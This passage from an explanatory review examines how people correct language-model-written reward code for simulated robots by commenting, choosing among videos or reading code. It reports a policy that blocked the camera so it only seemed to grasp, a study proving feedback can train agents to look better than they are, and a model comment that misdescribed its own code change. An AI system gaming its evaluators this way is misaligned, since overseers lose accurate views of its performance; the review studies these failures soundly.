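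Even the best model often failed to do what a comment asked. After the first turn, users rated 26.5% of its replies as good, compared with 18.1% for the original. The true shares may be higher because rating was optional.

Some users were much better teachers than others. Liang and colleagues gave the ten most successful users' chats a shared label, "top-user", and always used this label when the trained model wrote code. Without labels, success on unseen tasks fell by 10.5 percentage points in a test with two of the robots. Many top users began with short, simple instructions and added detail only when the robot got something wrong. They also used fewer exact numbers than other users, though the researchers call this analysis preliminary.

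A model trained on chats about three of the robots also did 31.5 percentage points better than the original on the other two. On eight tasks with real robots, the average success rate rose from 54% to 75%, while the number of turns stayed at 2.9. A second round of training, on chats with the improved models, brought no further gain.

This method teaches the model to satisfy people who watch the robot. If the code in a successful session rewarded something the user didn't want, but the simulation never showed it, that code became training data anyway. The researchers removed invalid and incorrect sessions, which made up less than 4% of the data, but success still meant that the behaviour looked right to the user.

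### Work since 2025

More recent research on reward code has concentrated on automatic feedback. Tayal and colleagues' 2026 survey describes CARD, a 2025 system that refines reward code using recorded trajectories, without training a policy in every round. Training less often would address the long wait between human comments in Xie and colleagues' set-up, but CARD's own feedback is automatic.

Newer models also write shorter code. In *Text2Touch* (2025), language models wrote reward functions for a robot hand that rotates objects by touch. These functions consistently outperformed a human-written one, using about a tenth as many simulator variables and a quarter as many lines. Shorter code should make it easier for a person to notice a dropped component like the humanoid's height bonus, but the comparison did not measure how well people understood the code.

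*Al-Khwarizmi* (2025) reports a less encouraging result from a related problem, in which a language model wrote code to model physical systems. People tried to improve some of its weakest models by commenting in each of five rounds. They could see the code and its scores on training and test data, which is more than Xie and colleagues' users saw. Errors in this kind of code show up directly in the test score, which should make it easier to correct than a reward function. Some of the models did improve, but in many cases the comments didn't raise the score.

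## Choosing among several trained policies

Choosing between videos is easier than saying what is wrong with one, because people can often recognise the better of two gaits without being able to describe the difference. But a choice gives the language model less information than a comment, because it shows only which policy the person liked. The model then has to infer from the reward functions what to change.

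### Best and worst of six

In ICPL, the system built by Yu and colleagues, GPT-4 writes six reward functions per round from a task description and the environment's code. If one doesn't run, GPT-4 writes a replacement, so every round produces six trained policies and a video of each. A person picks the best and worst videos.

The next prompt contains the code behind both videos, labelled as a good and a bad example, with the values of each component during training. For earlier rounds, it includes the component values for each winner and a description of how each winner's code differs from the previous winner's, generated by a separate call to a language model. It also includes an instruction to modify the good example and not the bad one, but no score or reason for the person's choice. After five rounds, the person picks the best of the five winners.

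By Yu and colleagues' count, finding the best of six videos takes five queries, since each comparison eliminates one video. Finding the worst of the remaining five takes four. That makes nine queries per round and 45 over five rounds, and the final choice among the winners adds four, for a total of 49. With $K$ videos per round and $N$ rounds, the formula is

$$Q = N\left[(K-1) + (K-2)\right] + (N-1) = 2N(K-1) - 1$$

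This compares methods more than it measures work. In practice, a volunteer watches six videos and types in the numbers of two.

Finding the worst video takes 20 of the 49 queries, and it may not be worth it. Yu and colleagues tested a version of the prompt without the history of earlier rounds. When they also removed the bad example, scores rose on four tasks, fell on three and stayed the same on two. In *Extending Test-Time Scaling*, Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) moved the loop to a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and still asked human judges for the best and the worst. In a version with a language model as the judge, the judge picked only the best candidate, and the bad example was chosen at random from the rest.

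### Comparison with learned reward models

Older methods learn a reward from people's comparisons without writing any code. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a neural network $\hat r$ takes the place of the reward function, and training adjusts it until it predicts which of two trajectories the person preferred. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of preferring trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ depends on the difference between their total rewards, $G_1$ and $G_2$:

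$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(G_1 - G_2)}}, \qquad G_i = \sum_t \hat r(s^i_t, a^i_t)$$

If one trajectory's total is higher by 1, it wins 73% of the time. The network starts with no information about the task, so it needs many comparisons.

Yu and colleagues compared ICPL with three such methods on nine IsaacGym tasks, giving the three methods budgets of 49 to 15,000 queries. They used proxy preferences for every choice. Every method reached the maximum on the two easiest tasks, balancing a pole and balancing a ball. The table covers the other seven tasks and gives the best result among the three methods for preference learning. In the "no feedback" control, GPT-4 wrote 30 reward functions without any information about the results. Higher scores are better on every task, and the brackets show standard deviations over five experiments.

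| Task | Preference learning, 49 queries | Preference learning, 15,000 queries | No feedback | ICPL, proxy preferences | ICPL, real volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter (hovering) | −1.07 | −0.23 | −0.041 (0.32) | −0.020 (0.09) | −0.018 (0.29) |
| Anymal (following commands) | −1.34 | −0.73 | −0.016 (0.50) | −0.007 (0.35) | – |
| Ant (running) | 5.99 | 8.54 | 9.35 (2.35) | 12.04 (1.69) | 11.14 (0.37) |
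| Humanoid (running) | 3.67 | 6.16 | 8.31 (1.63) | 9.23 (0.93) | 8.39 (0.53) |
| Franka (opening a cabinet) | 0.05 | 0.86 | 1.00 (0.22) | 1.00 (0.24) | – |
| ShadowHand (turning an object) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 9.48 (2.44) | 13.23 (1.88) | 10.74 (0.92) |
| AllegroHand (turning an object) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 23.88 (7.91) | 25.03 (3.72) | 24.13 (6.52) |

With proxy preferences, ICPL beat the learned reward models on all seven tasks, even when those models had about 300 times as many queries. Yu and colleagues claim more cautiously that ICPL needs at least 30 times fewer queries. Scoring explains part of the gap, because each entry is the highest score from five experiments, and an ICPL experiment keeps the best of 30 policies while a preference learning experiment trains only one. But this can't explain the difference on ShadowHand, where ICPL scored 13 successes in a row and preference learning scored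 0.3.

Most of ICPL's advantage comes from GPT-4's prior knowledge. The control used no preferences, yet it beat preference learning with 15,000 queries on every task in the table. The neural network in preference learning isn't given the task description or the simulator's code, which GPT-4 can use to write a decent first draft of the reward function. The difference between the control and ICPL better measures what the choices contributed. With proxy preferences, this difference is larger than either standard deviation on Ant and ShadowHand, and smaller on the other tasks.

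Yu and colleagues also ran Eureka, which gave GPT-4 the actual scores, with six candidates per round. It did about as well as ICPL. If the choices are always right, withholding the scores from GPT-4 seems to hurt performance little.

### Real volunteers

Five student volunteers with no experience of these tasks then made the choices for five of the tasks. Yu and colleagues left out the tasks that GPT-4 could solve without feedback. They also left out Anymal, because people found it hard to tell from a video whether the robot was following its randomly chosen commands.

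The volunteers' scores are higher than the control's on all five tasks, but Yu and colleagues count only three as improvements. They presumably left out Humanoid and AllegroHand, where the margin is about 1%. Even the other three margins are smaller than the control's standard deviation. On Quadcopter, the volunteers' advantage is 0.02 and both standard deviations are around 0.3.

These scores are also the highest of five experiments, so they are a poor guide to a typical one. The paper doesn't give the averages, but the published figures put limits on them, because the largest of five numbers is always between about 0.45 and 2 standard deviations above their mean. On Ant, the volunteers' mean must be at least 10.4 and the control's at most 8.3. On ShadowHand, the volunteers' mean must be at least 8.9 and the control's at most 8.4. The volunteers' runs were therefore better on average on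 these two tasks, but the figures for the other three aren't enough to tell which runs were better.

It is less certain that the choices caused the improvement. The volunteers' runs used GPT-4o, while the proxy experiments used GPT-4. The control's figures are identical in both comparisons, so it apparently ran only on GPT-4. But the control had an advantage, because its best policy was selected using the true score, while the volunteers had to choose theirs by eye.

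On four of the five tasks, the volunteers did worse than the proxy preferences, most clearly on ShadowHand. The volunteers sometimes misjudged which policy was better. In one humanoid run, a volunteer twice did not choose the fastest policy, but the score of the chosen policies rose from 4.5 in the first round to 7.0 in the fifth.

### A human-like jump

These five tasks all have a known score, so a person isn't really needed. Yu and colleagues also tried the human-like jump, which has no known score. The policies most often learned to lift one leg, push off with the other and lower the raised leg late to stay in the air longer. This meets the minimal definition of a jump because the humanoid leaves the ground.

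In the first round, the volunteer rejected this behaviour and chose a humanoid that appeared to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before taking off. A score based on height would have eliminated the first-round policy that led to this one.

For comparison, GPT-4o or GPT-4 wrote 180 reward functions for the same task without feedback, and a volunteer picked the best of the resulting videos. Twenty other volunteers then saw the two jumps in random order, and 17 preferred the one from ICPL. If the two had been equally good, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have had a probability of about 0.3%. The vote covers only one pair of videos, but the comparison is demanding because the control also included a human choice at the end, though none along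 the way.

### Pairwise votes and a population of rewards

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, collected both choices and comments on three simulated tasks: driving a car through a neighbourhood, running as a humanoid and opening a door with a robot hand. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 reward functions per round for seven rounds. After each round, ten evaluators each watched 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos and chose the better video in each pair or declared a tie. That makes 200 comparisons per round and 1,400 for the whole search, against 49 for ICPL.

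The Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players, turns these votes into a fitness score $\sigma$ for each reward function. Every function starts at 1500. When A meets B, the system calculates the expected result for A and then adjusts A's rating according to the actual result $f$, which is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\sigma_B - \sigma_A)/400}}, \qquad \sigma_A \leftarrow \sigma_A + 32\,(f - E_A)$$

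When two functions rated 1500 are compared, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. If a function rated 1600 loses to one rated 1500, it drops 20.5 points, because its expected result was 0.64. The formula for $E_A$ is the Bradley–Terry model on a different scale. Evaluators also compared policies from different rounds, so later functions didn't get good ratings just by beating weak ones from the same round.

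The comments came from checkboxes. Evaluators ticked which aspects of the driving were satisfactory and which needed work, and a template turned the ticks into text for GPT-4. In one printed example, they approved of the collision avoidance, lane keeping, speed and turns but not the smoothness of the steering. GPT-4 responded by changing the bonus for smooth steering. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the last four steering actions, the old and new bonuses, leaving out a scaling constant, were

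$$e^{-s/0.1} \quad\text{and}\quad e^{-(s/0.1)^2}$$

According to GPT-4's explanation, the change would penalize small corrections less and erratic steering more. The new formula does this, raising the bonus from 0.61 to 0.78 at $s = 0.05$ and lowering it from 0.14 to 0.02 at $s = 0.2$. But it also weakens the incentive to improve when steering is very erratic. Reducing $s$ from 0.3 to 0.2 used to add 0.09 to the bonus and now adds only 0.02.

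REvolve keeps a population of reward functions, divided into 13 groups called islands, whereas Eureka keeps one winner per round. To write a new function, GPT-4 either changes one component of an existing function (mutation) or combines the best components of two functions from the same island (crossover). Functions with higher ratings are more likely to be chosen for mutation or crossover. A new function joins its island if its rating is at least the island's average, and functions occasionally move between islands. On the driving task, using both mutation and crossover worked better than using either alone.

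### Human and automatic feedback

Hazra and colleagues compared REvolve with a version of Eureka that received the same kind of human feedback. They also ran both systems with Eureka's usual automatic feedback, using a hand-written fitness function for each task. New evaluators then compared the best policies from each system. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings.

| Source of the policy | Feedback | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand |
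|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | – | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | Human | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve | Automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka | Human | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka | Automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-written reward | – | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised both systems' ratings on all three tasks, by an average of 80 points, which corresponds to winning about 61% of comparisons. Keeping a population had almost as large an effect. With the same kind of feedback, REvolve's rating was on average 76 points higher than Eureka's.

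On the humanoid task, the automatic version selected policies for average forward speed, with a score of zero for falling over, and its best policy averaged 4.71. Surprisingly, the best policy from human feedback averaged 5.67, even though the evaluators were judging the whole movement. Hazra and colleagues suggest that a single number such as speed gives GPT-4 less information than detailed comments do. If so, the comments may have mattered more than the votes, but the experiment can't separate their effects because the human version always included both.

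Each search ran with only two random seeds because training was expensive, and the published ratings have no margins of error. Elo ratings also depend on the number and order of the comparisons. The ranking of the systems is fairly consistent across the three tasks, but the exact gaps in rating could easily differ in another run.

### One survivor or many

Hazra and colleagues argue that keeping only the best candidate makes a search converge too early. Eureka discards reward functions with low ratings, which may contain a component that the best one lacks. Keeping a population of reward functions preserves such components without training extra policies.

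*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026), by researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this idea more broadly by comparing six existing methods on up to 21 simulated robot tasks. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the reward functions. Each search had five rounds of eight candidates, except for one method that trains far fewer policies. REvolve performed best on three of the four groups of tasks. However, no people took part in the searches, and REvolve used the benchmark's scores in place of human votes.

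The researchers then added 30 individual design choices, one at a time, to three simpler methods, including Eureka. Neither a population of 16 survivors nor a pair of islands brought a clear benefit. Only four choices clearly helped:

- testing the version of the policy that earned the most under its own reward during training, when the last version may be worse
- summarising the feedback before giving it to the model
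- using task success as the fitness function
- showing the model the last four turns of the conversation.

REvolve's good result may therefore come from a combination of its features, or from something other than its population. For example, REvolve gave the model a simplified description of the environment, while Eureka gave it the full source code. The researchers also built their own method, ERA-S, by adding a few simple choices to an existing system. ERA-S keeps only the best reward found so far, and it outperformed REvolve across the 21 tasks. This is good evidence that a search doesn't need a population when an exact score picks the winner. When people pick the winner, a population may have another advantage, because a good reward function can survive one mistaken vote. Nobody seems to have tested this separately.

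### What changes from round to round

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also found that each further round helped less. The researchers think this is because most reward functions are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. One of the humanoid runs that Yu and colleagues print follows this pattern. Over the first four rounds, the weight on speed went from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the score rose from 5.8 to 8.1. GPT-4 added its first new component, a bonus for staying upright, in the fifth round, and the score rose by another 0.1.

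A mistake in the form of a component can survive this kind of tuning. In the humanoid run where a volunteer twice missed the fastest policy, GPT-4o's first reward function had three penalties: for using a lot of force, for extreme joint angles and for large actions. With $x$ for the amount of force, angle or action, each one had the form

$$-0.01\,e^{-x/T}$$

This subtracts the most when $x$ is zero and almost nothing when $x$ is large, so it punishes gentle movement. In the second round, GPT-4o lowered $T$ from 1 to 0.1 and wrote in a code comment that this made the penalty "more significant", but the change made the term vanish at even smaller values of $x$. The form was unchanged in the fourth round, and Yu and colleagues also describe these terms as penalties for excessive force and large actions.

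The volunteer could not have noticed this, because the three terms had hardly any effect on the behaviour. In the first version, they could change the reward by at most 0.03 per step, while running at 3 metres per second earned about 19. Choosing among videos can only remove mistakes that make one policy look worse than another.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured whether repeated rounds bring the reward closer to the one that came with the benchmark. The researchers used EPIC, a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two functions lead to the same optimal policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On ten tasks with a robot arm, the best rewards from four methods started at a distance of about 0.2 to 0.3. Over five rounds, the average distance rose slightly for every method. The distance fell significantly in one of the 40 combinations of method and task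 and rose significantly in ten. Rewards closer to the benchmark's own did not produce better policies. A rising score is therefore no sign that the code is getting closer to the designer's own reward. The new rewards were not necessarily wrong, since a reward can differ from the designer's score and still be better to learn from, as the penalty for thirst showed in Singh and colleagues' simulation.

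A search can also spend its budget on one large round instead of several small ones. For a person who only picks the best video each time, the number of queries is the same either way. Picking the best of $K$ takes $K-1$ comparisons, so $N$ rounds and a final choice take

$$N(K-1) + (N-1) = NK - 1$$

which is one fewer than the total number of videos. Additional rounds cost waiting time, because the person has to come back after each round of training.

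The rounds of feedback often made little difference on the ten robot-arm tasks. The researchers gave Eureka 80 candidates per task and compared a single round of 80, which involves no feedback, with five rounds that shrank from 40 candidates to 5. The five rounds raised the success rate by an average of 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.02). Many of these tasks are easy for Claude Opus 5, but even on the three hardest the gain was only 0.02 (−0.05 to 0.09). With 16 candidates, dividing them into rounds made no difference on seven tasks, but a single round did worst on the other three, which included putting a peg into a hole.

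In the jump vote, by contrast, a search that a person guided through six rounds clearly beat 180 attempts made without feedback. This may be because a language model can guess what opening a drawer requires, but its first drafts for a human-like jump rarely include anything close to what people want. If so, choosing early which attempts to build on matters more than having many attempts.

A policy can also score well on a benchmark while behaving in a way people would not choose. Two of the researchers rated videos of 67 humanoid policies for walking and crawling. Nine of them earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A scripted humanoid that hopped while facing backwards earned about as much.

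### Choosing without retraining

In ICPL and REvolve, people have to wait for new policies to train before they can choose again. *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) avoids this wait by training one policy in advance for a whole family of rewards. The policy controls Pupper, a small four-legged robot, and its input includes five numbers: a target speed, a target pitch (how far the body tilts forwards or backwards) and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. Changing these numbers changes the reward, and the policy can adjust its movement without more training.

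The user describes a behaviour, such as walking happily. GPT-4, given examples of descriptions with matching numbers, proposes four different settings. The user watches the robot try all four and ranks them. An algorithm then searches for the five numbers that best explain the ranking under the Bradley–Terry model, and the robot uses them immediately. The final behaviour can therefore differ from all four proposals.

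Clark and colleagues say this takes four queries, but they count each ranked video as a query. Ranking four videos gives six pairwise preferences, so their figure isn't comparable with ICPL's 49. To get more data from each ranking, they assume that if a user prefers one video to another, every short segment of the first is better than every short segment of the second. This is reasonable for a steady gait but would fail for a behaviour with distinct stages.

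In simulation, an expert chose the correct numbers for five emotions, and proxy preferences supplied the rankings. The mean squared error of the final numbers was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 when the four candidates were random, and 0.821 when GPT-4 set the numbers directly. The first error is 51% and 73% lower than the other two, although Clark and colleagues state reductions of 53% and 62%. When 11 people watched the resulting behaviours, they preferred the combined method in 76% of comparisons.

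Another five people used the system themselves, each with two behaviours they chose. They could also try correcting GPT-4's first attempt with written comments, which allows a direct comparison between ranking and commenting. The table gives their average ratings, from 1 to 7, of how well the robot's behaviour matched what they had in mind.

| Method | Rating |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 sets the numbers | 3.9 |
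| GPT-4 sets the numbers, then revises them after written feedback | 4.2 |
| User ranks four random candidates | 4.0 |
| User ranks four candidates from GPT-4 | 5.5 |

Clark and colleagues add on their project page that one round of written feedback improved the behaviour only 40% of the time. Many people can't ask for a trot or a pace because they don't know the difference, but they can see which looks more playful. The study had only five users and ten behaviours, so it is weak evidence of how much better ranking works than written feedback. The task also suits ranking unusually well, because five numbers describe everything the robot can do.

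The method cannot add components to the reward. A user who wants the robot to lift its feet higher has no number to change, and none of the four videos will show that. Clark and colleagues expect that more numbers would make it harder for GPT-4 to make good proposals and that the algorithm would need more rankings. When GPT-4 rewrites the code, it can add a component that nobody planned for, such as the penalty for a low torso in the humanoid's duck walk, but the person then has to wait for another training run to see the result.

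## What a person can judge from a video

People who comment on a policy or choose between several get most of their information from short videos. Watching a video helps them spot faults that nobody thought to rule out. The instruction to make the humanoid run did not mention squat jumps, and the instruction to make the Ant lie down did not specify which side should face up, but someone watching could see that the result was wrong.

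An early example is the backflip in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a joint project with DeepMind. A person compared pairs of clips of a simulated one-legged robot about 900 times, which took less than an hour, and a model learned a reward from these choices. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand:

$$R = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1m + 0.05s)$$

Here $b$ is the speed of backward rotation, $h$ is the height of the body, $m$ is high when the motors push the joints the way they are already moving, and $s$ is the speed of backward travel. This reward also produced a backflip, but the researchers thought it much less elegant. The formula has no term for a clean landing or graceful movement, but a viewer can prefer both without defining them.

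Videos can mislead people in three ways. The video may not show the variable that matters, the runs shown may not include the bad case, or the viewer may see a fault but be unable to tell what caused it.

### Variables that the video does not show

Yu and colleagues left Anymal, a four-legged robot that follows random commands, out of their trials with volunteers because viewers couldn't tell from a video what the command was. A robot that trots smoothly to the left looks equally good to them whether it was supposed to go left or right.

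In the remaining tasks, the volunteers had to estimate the score from what they could see. For the quadcopter, they looked at how quickly it moved and whether it became stable at the end. For the robot hands, the video showed the target orientation near the object, but people found it hard to judge exactly how much the two differed. They could instead watch how often the target changed, since a new one appears whenever the hand reaches the old one. This is a good substitute because the score also counts successes.

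For the running tasks, the volunteers compared how long the robots took to cover the same distance. This was less reliable because the robots ran in different directions and with different postures. The table shows how one volunteer, who did not know the scores, judged the first six humanoid policies.

| Policy | Score | Volunteer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.59 | Mostly spinning, rejected |
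| 1 | 2.74 | Slower |
| 2 | 4.52 | Fastest, chosen |
| 3 | 0.19 | Mostly spinning, rejected |
| 4 | 2.52 | Slower |
| 5 | 5.94 | Slower than policy 2 |

The volunteer judged speed by how soon a robot left the picture. Policies 2 and 5 ran in slightly different directions, and a robot that heads for the nearest edge leaves sooner without running faster. The volunteer therefore chose one policy over another that scored 31% higher. In the fourth round, the volunteer chose a policy that scored 6.36 over one that scored 6.81. Both mistakes were in choosing between the two best policies, and the volunteer had no trouble rejecting the bad ones.

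These choices may not have been mistakes. The score is a policy's best result at any of the regular checks during training, whereas the video shows the policy at the end. If policy 5 peaked early and then got worse, it would have a high score and a mediocre video. Yu and colleagues blame the running direction and do not discuss this possibility.

A policy can also exploit what the camera doesn't show. In another of OpenAI's experiments, people judged video clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. An arrow showing the commanded direction might similarly have made Anymal suitable for volunteers. Yu and colleagues suggest combining people's choices with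 partial metrics for such tasks.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that a person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and chooses between trajectories on that basis, with some randomness. They prove that under certain conditions, training on such choices always produces a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, takes extra steps to make a good impression, or does both. Knowing exactly what the person can't see sometimes makes it possible to work out what they want from their choices. In other realistic cases, some ambiguity remains however the feedback is interpreted.

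These results apply to rewards learned directly from people's choices, as in the grasping experiment. When the reward is code, training raises the total reward that the code returns, and the person's opinion only matters between rounds. Training therefore selects less strongly for policies that look good on camera. But if one of six policies happens to look better than it is, a person may still choose it, and the language model will then build on the reward code used to train it.

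### Judging against a written specification

People judge videos well when they know exactly what to look for and can see it. Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* with two kinds of reward code written by GPT-4o. A flat reward function takes only the current state and action as inputs. A hierarchical one has one part that rewards the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and another that rewards how the agent carries out the chosen subtask.

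In one simulation, a robot had to deliver food and medical kits. The specification required it to deliver everything of one type before switching to the other (persistence) and to avoid danger zones while carrying something (safety). In the other simulation, an agent had to make a salad, chopping the tomato first, then the onion, then the lettuce.

Qian and colleagues recruited 40 people online, removed those who had misunderstood the specification, and kept the responses of 30, 15 for each simulation. Each participant watched four or six videos, half from each kind of reward, without knowing which was which. They could replay the videos and had to answer a factual question about each one, such as the order of the deliveries, before rating how well it matched the specification. All the policies in the videos completed the basic task.

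On a scale from 1 to 5, the hierarchical rewards averaged 4.76 for persistence and the flat ones averaged 2.42. For chopping, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. The ratings for safety were similar. Qian and colleagues had also written a formula to score each specification, so the viewers' ratings can be compared with computed scores. The table gives the share of policies that scored perfectly on each measure.

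| Specification | Reward | Perfect computed score | Top rating from every viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Flat | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Persistence | Hierarchical | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| Safety | Flat | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| Safety | Hierarchical | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Chopping | Flat | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Chopping | Hierarchical | 92.9% | 71.4% |

The two measures give the same totals for persistence. The viewers were stricter about safety and about the hierarchical policies for chopping, but a single rating of 4 was enough to remove a policy from the last column. These results show what attentive people can do with a clear written rule about visible events. Someone correcting a reward function often has no such rule, and nobody checks whether they watched the video properly.

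A viewer can judge a robot's behaviour accurately and still miss a fault in the reward function. The flat function can't reward persistence properly because it has no record of what the robot delivered last. In one such function that Qian and colleagues print, GPT-4o set the last delivery to −1, with the comment "To be inferred from context", and offered a bonus for picking up an object of the same type. No object has the type −1, so the agent presumably never earned the bonus. But a robot can deliver everything of one type first by chance, as one of the five policies trained without any reward for persistence did. If a policy trained with the useless bonus did the same, a viewer would rightly give it the top rating, and the bonus would stay in the code.

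### Bad cases that the sample misses

A video shows only one run, and a policy may fail only occasionally. If a fault appears in a proportion $p$ of runs, the probability that $n$ independent videos all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a fault appears in 5% of runs, a person who watches ten videos has a $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$ chance of missing it. They would need to watch 59 videos to have a 95% chance of seeing it. In ICPL, a volunteer sees one video of each policy, so they would miss this fault 95% of the time. Xie and colleagues used 100 runs to judge the Ant lying down. A person who watched that many would have only a 0.6% chance of missing the fault, but at 30 seconds per video this would take 50 minutes for a single policy.

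Ten videos without a fault are also weak evidence that a policy is reliable. A policy that fails in 26% of runs would still have a 5% chance of showing no failures in ten. This calculation assumes that the viewer recognises the fault every time and that the runs are independent. If every run starts from the same position, even a large number of videos may miss a fault that depends on where the robot starts.

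*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) studied how the choice of runs affects people's judgement. Participants corrected an agent on a small grid and then judged whether the updated agent was better. The agent earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for each step. Participants knew these values, so they had a much clearer standard than someone judging a gait.

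In each of five rounds, a participant watched the agent on one board and marked the actions they would have chosen instead. The system then searched a set of policies trained in advance and picked the one that agreed most with these corrections. Participants in three of the four groups saw the old and new policies side by side and chose which to keep. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, one on a random board, and one on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. The fourth group saw no comparison and had to accept every update. The researchers recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280. They told participants beforehand that an update could make the agent worse.

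In the group without a comparison, 74% of the updates improved the score on the corrected board, but only 65% improved the average over 18 test boards. So at least 9% of the updates helped on the board the participant had watched but not on average.

The next table compares the groups that saw the corrected board and the board with the biggest difference.

| What participants had to judge | Same board | Board with the biggest difference |
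|---|---|---|
| Improvements, on the corrected board | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct |
| Deteriorations, on average over 18 boards | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct |

People who saw the corrected board again were better at recognising improvements on that board. But when an update made the agent worse overall, they chose correctly less often than chance. Solomon and colleagues attribute this to a tendency to assume that feedback always helps. The choice of board may also explain some of it, because an update can help on the corrected board but do harm on others. Participants could then have judged the videos correctly and still made the wrong choice.

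Participants did not notice that the familiar board was less informative. The groups were about equally satisfied with what they saw, and those who saw the same board again rated it higher on how well it showed the effect of their feedback. A person who corrects a reward function and then replays the scene that prompted the correction may likewise feel well informed.

Choosing the most informative board required the true score, which is often unavailable when a person has to judge a video. Software could instead look for starting positions from which the old and new policies behave most differently, though a big difference in behaviour may not matter much for the task. Solomon and colleagues also used ready-made policies, so their study did not test whether people can judge updates that come from revised reward code.

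### Faults whose cause is not visible

Suppose a video shows the robot hand from the cube example resting on the cube without moving it. The reward for bringing the cube to the mark may be too small, or the penalty for effort may be too large. The reward function may also be fine, and training may have stopped too early. The video looks the same in all three cases, but each needs a different correction. A person can report that the hand isn't moving the cube, but the language model then has to guess the cause. If it guesses wrong, it may rewrite the reward function when the robot only needed more training.

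*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people could identify the cause of a failure from a video. Seventy online participants watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple two-dimensional game with unusual recipes. The researchers had deliberately trained the agent in a kitchen that never changed, then altered something in it. Participants chose which object had changed from a list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance (6%) of being right.

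The 33 people in the control group saw the video and four still images, including one from the moment the agent first went wrong. The other 37 also saw generated pictures of what the scene would have had to look like for the agent to take the right action.

| What the researchers changed | Video and stills | With pictures of the expected scene |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 33.3% | 86.5% |
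| Blocked an essential object | 27.3% | 62.2% |
| Removed an essential object | 42.4% | 83.8% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 3.0% | 27.0% |
| All four | 26.5% | 64.9% |

Without the extra pictures, people identified the cause only about a quarter of the time, even though they knew that something in the kitchen had changed. They did worst on the non-essential object, which only one of the 33 identified. People probably looked for a cause that made sense for the recipe, while the agent depended on something irrelevant to it. The extra pictures helped in every case, and both groups spent about three and a half minutes on each failure.

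The cause in this study was always a change in the environment, and at least one still image showed the object involved. A fault in a reward function isn't visible in the scene, so people may find it even harder to identify, but the study didn't test this.

Viewers can narrow down a cause by choosing which runs to watch. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, a tool for searching recorded runs. The user selects from menus how a clip should begin and end and what should change in between, and the tool shows up to four matching clips. In a test, 40 people recruited online trained for about ten minutes and then answered six questions about matching searches to clips or descriptions. About 90% answered correctly on four of the six. However, an expert has to decide in advance which features people can search for.

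The researchers then gave 13 graduate students a simulated car with a hidden fault. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, then tried to crash into other cars. Eight students could search for clips, and five had a fixed set of 40 highlights. One student in the search group watched two example videos of the fault and saw that the car had been above another car in the second lane both times. The student could not tell whether the lane mattered, so they proposed searching for clips where the car was above another car in the second lane, and for clips where this happened in a different lane.

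A search like this can show when a fault occurs, which would make a comment to the language model more precise. Someone still has to look at the component values or read the code to find out which reward component encourages the fault, or whether any does.

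## Whether readers notice that reward code does not match the intent

Some faults, such as the delivery bonus that the robot could never earn, never show up in a video, so someone has to read the reward code to find them. Generated code seems well suited to this because it is usually short and has descriptive names and comments. Ma and colleagues describe Eureka's code as "clean and interpretable" and suitable for people to inspect and edit afterwards. But clean code can still lead to behaviour that is hard to predict.

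### A messy function and a clean one

Ma and colleagues support their claim by printing two reward functions for PushBlock, a task for two simulated robot hands. The human-written function has 39 inputs and many lines that its author disabled but never deleted. One comment describes the total as including terms for orientation, the size of the actions, success and falling. None of these is in the sum that the function returns, which is only

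$$R = 7.4 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} d_i - 5\,(g_L + g_R)$$

Here each $d_i$ is the distance from one finger to the handle on its side, and $g_L$ and $g_R$ are the distances from the left and right handles to their own targets. The variable for the last part has "up" in its name but doesn't measure height.

Eureka's function has five inputs, a comment for every step and no leftover code. With $p$ for the position of the block, $G_L$ and $G_R$ for the two goals, and $H_L$ and $H_R$ for the two hands, it returns

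$$R = \tfrac14\left(e^{-0.5|p-G_L|} + e^{-0.5|p-G_R|} + e^{-0.1|p-H_L|} + e^{-0.1|p-H_R|}\right)$$

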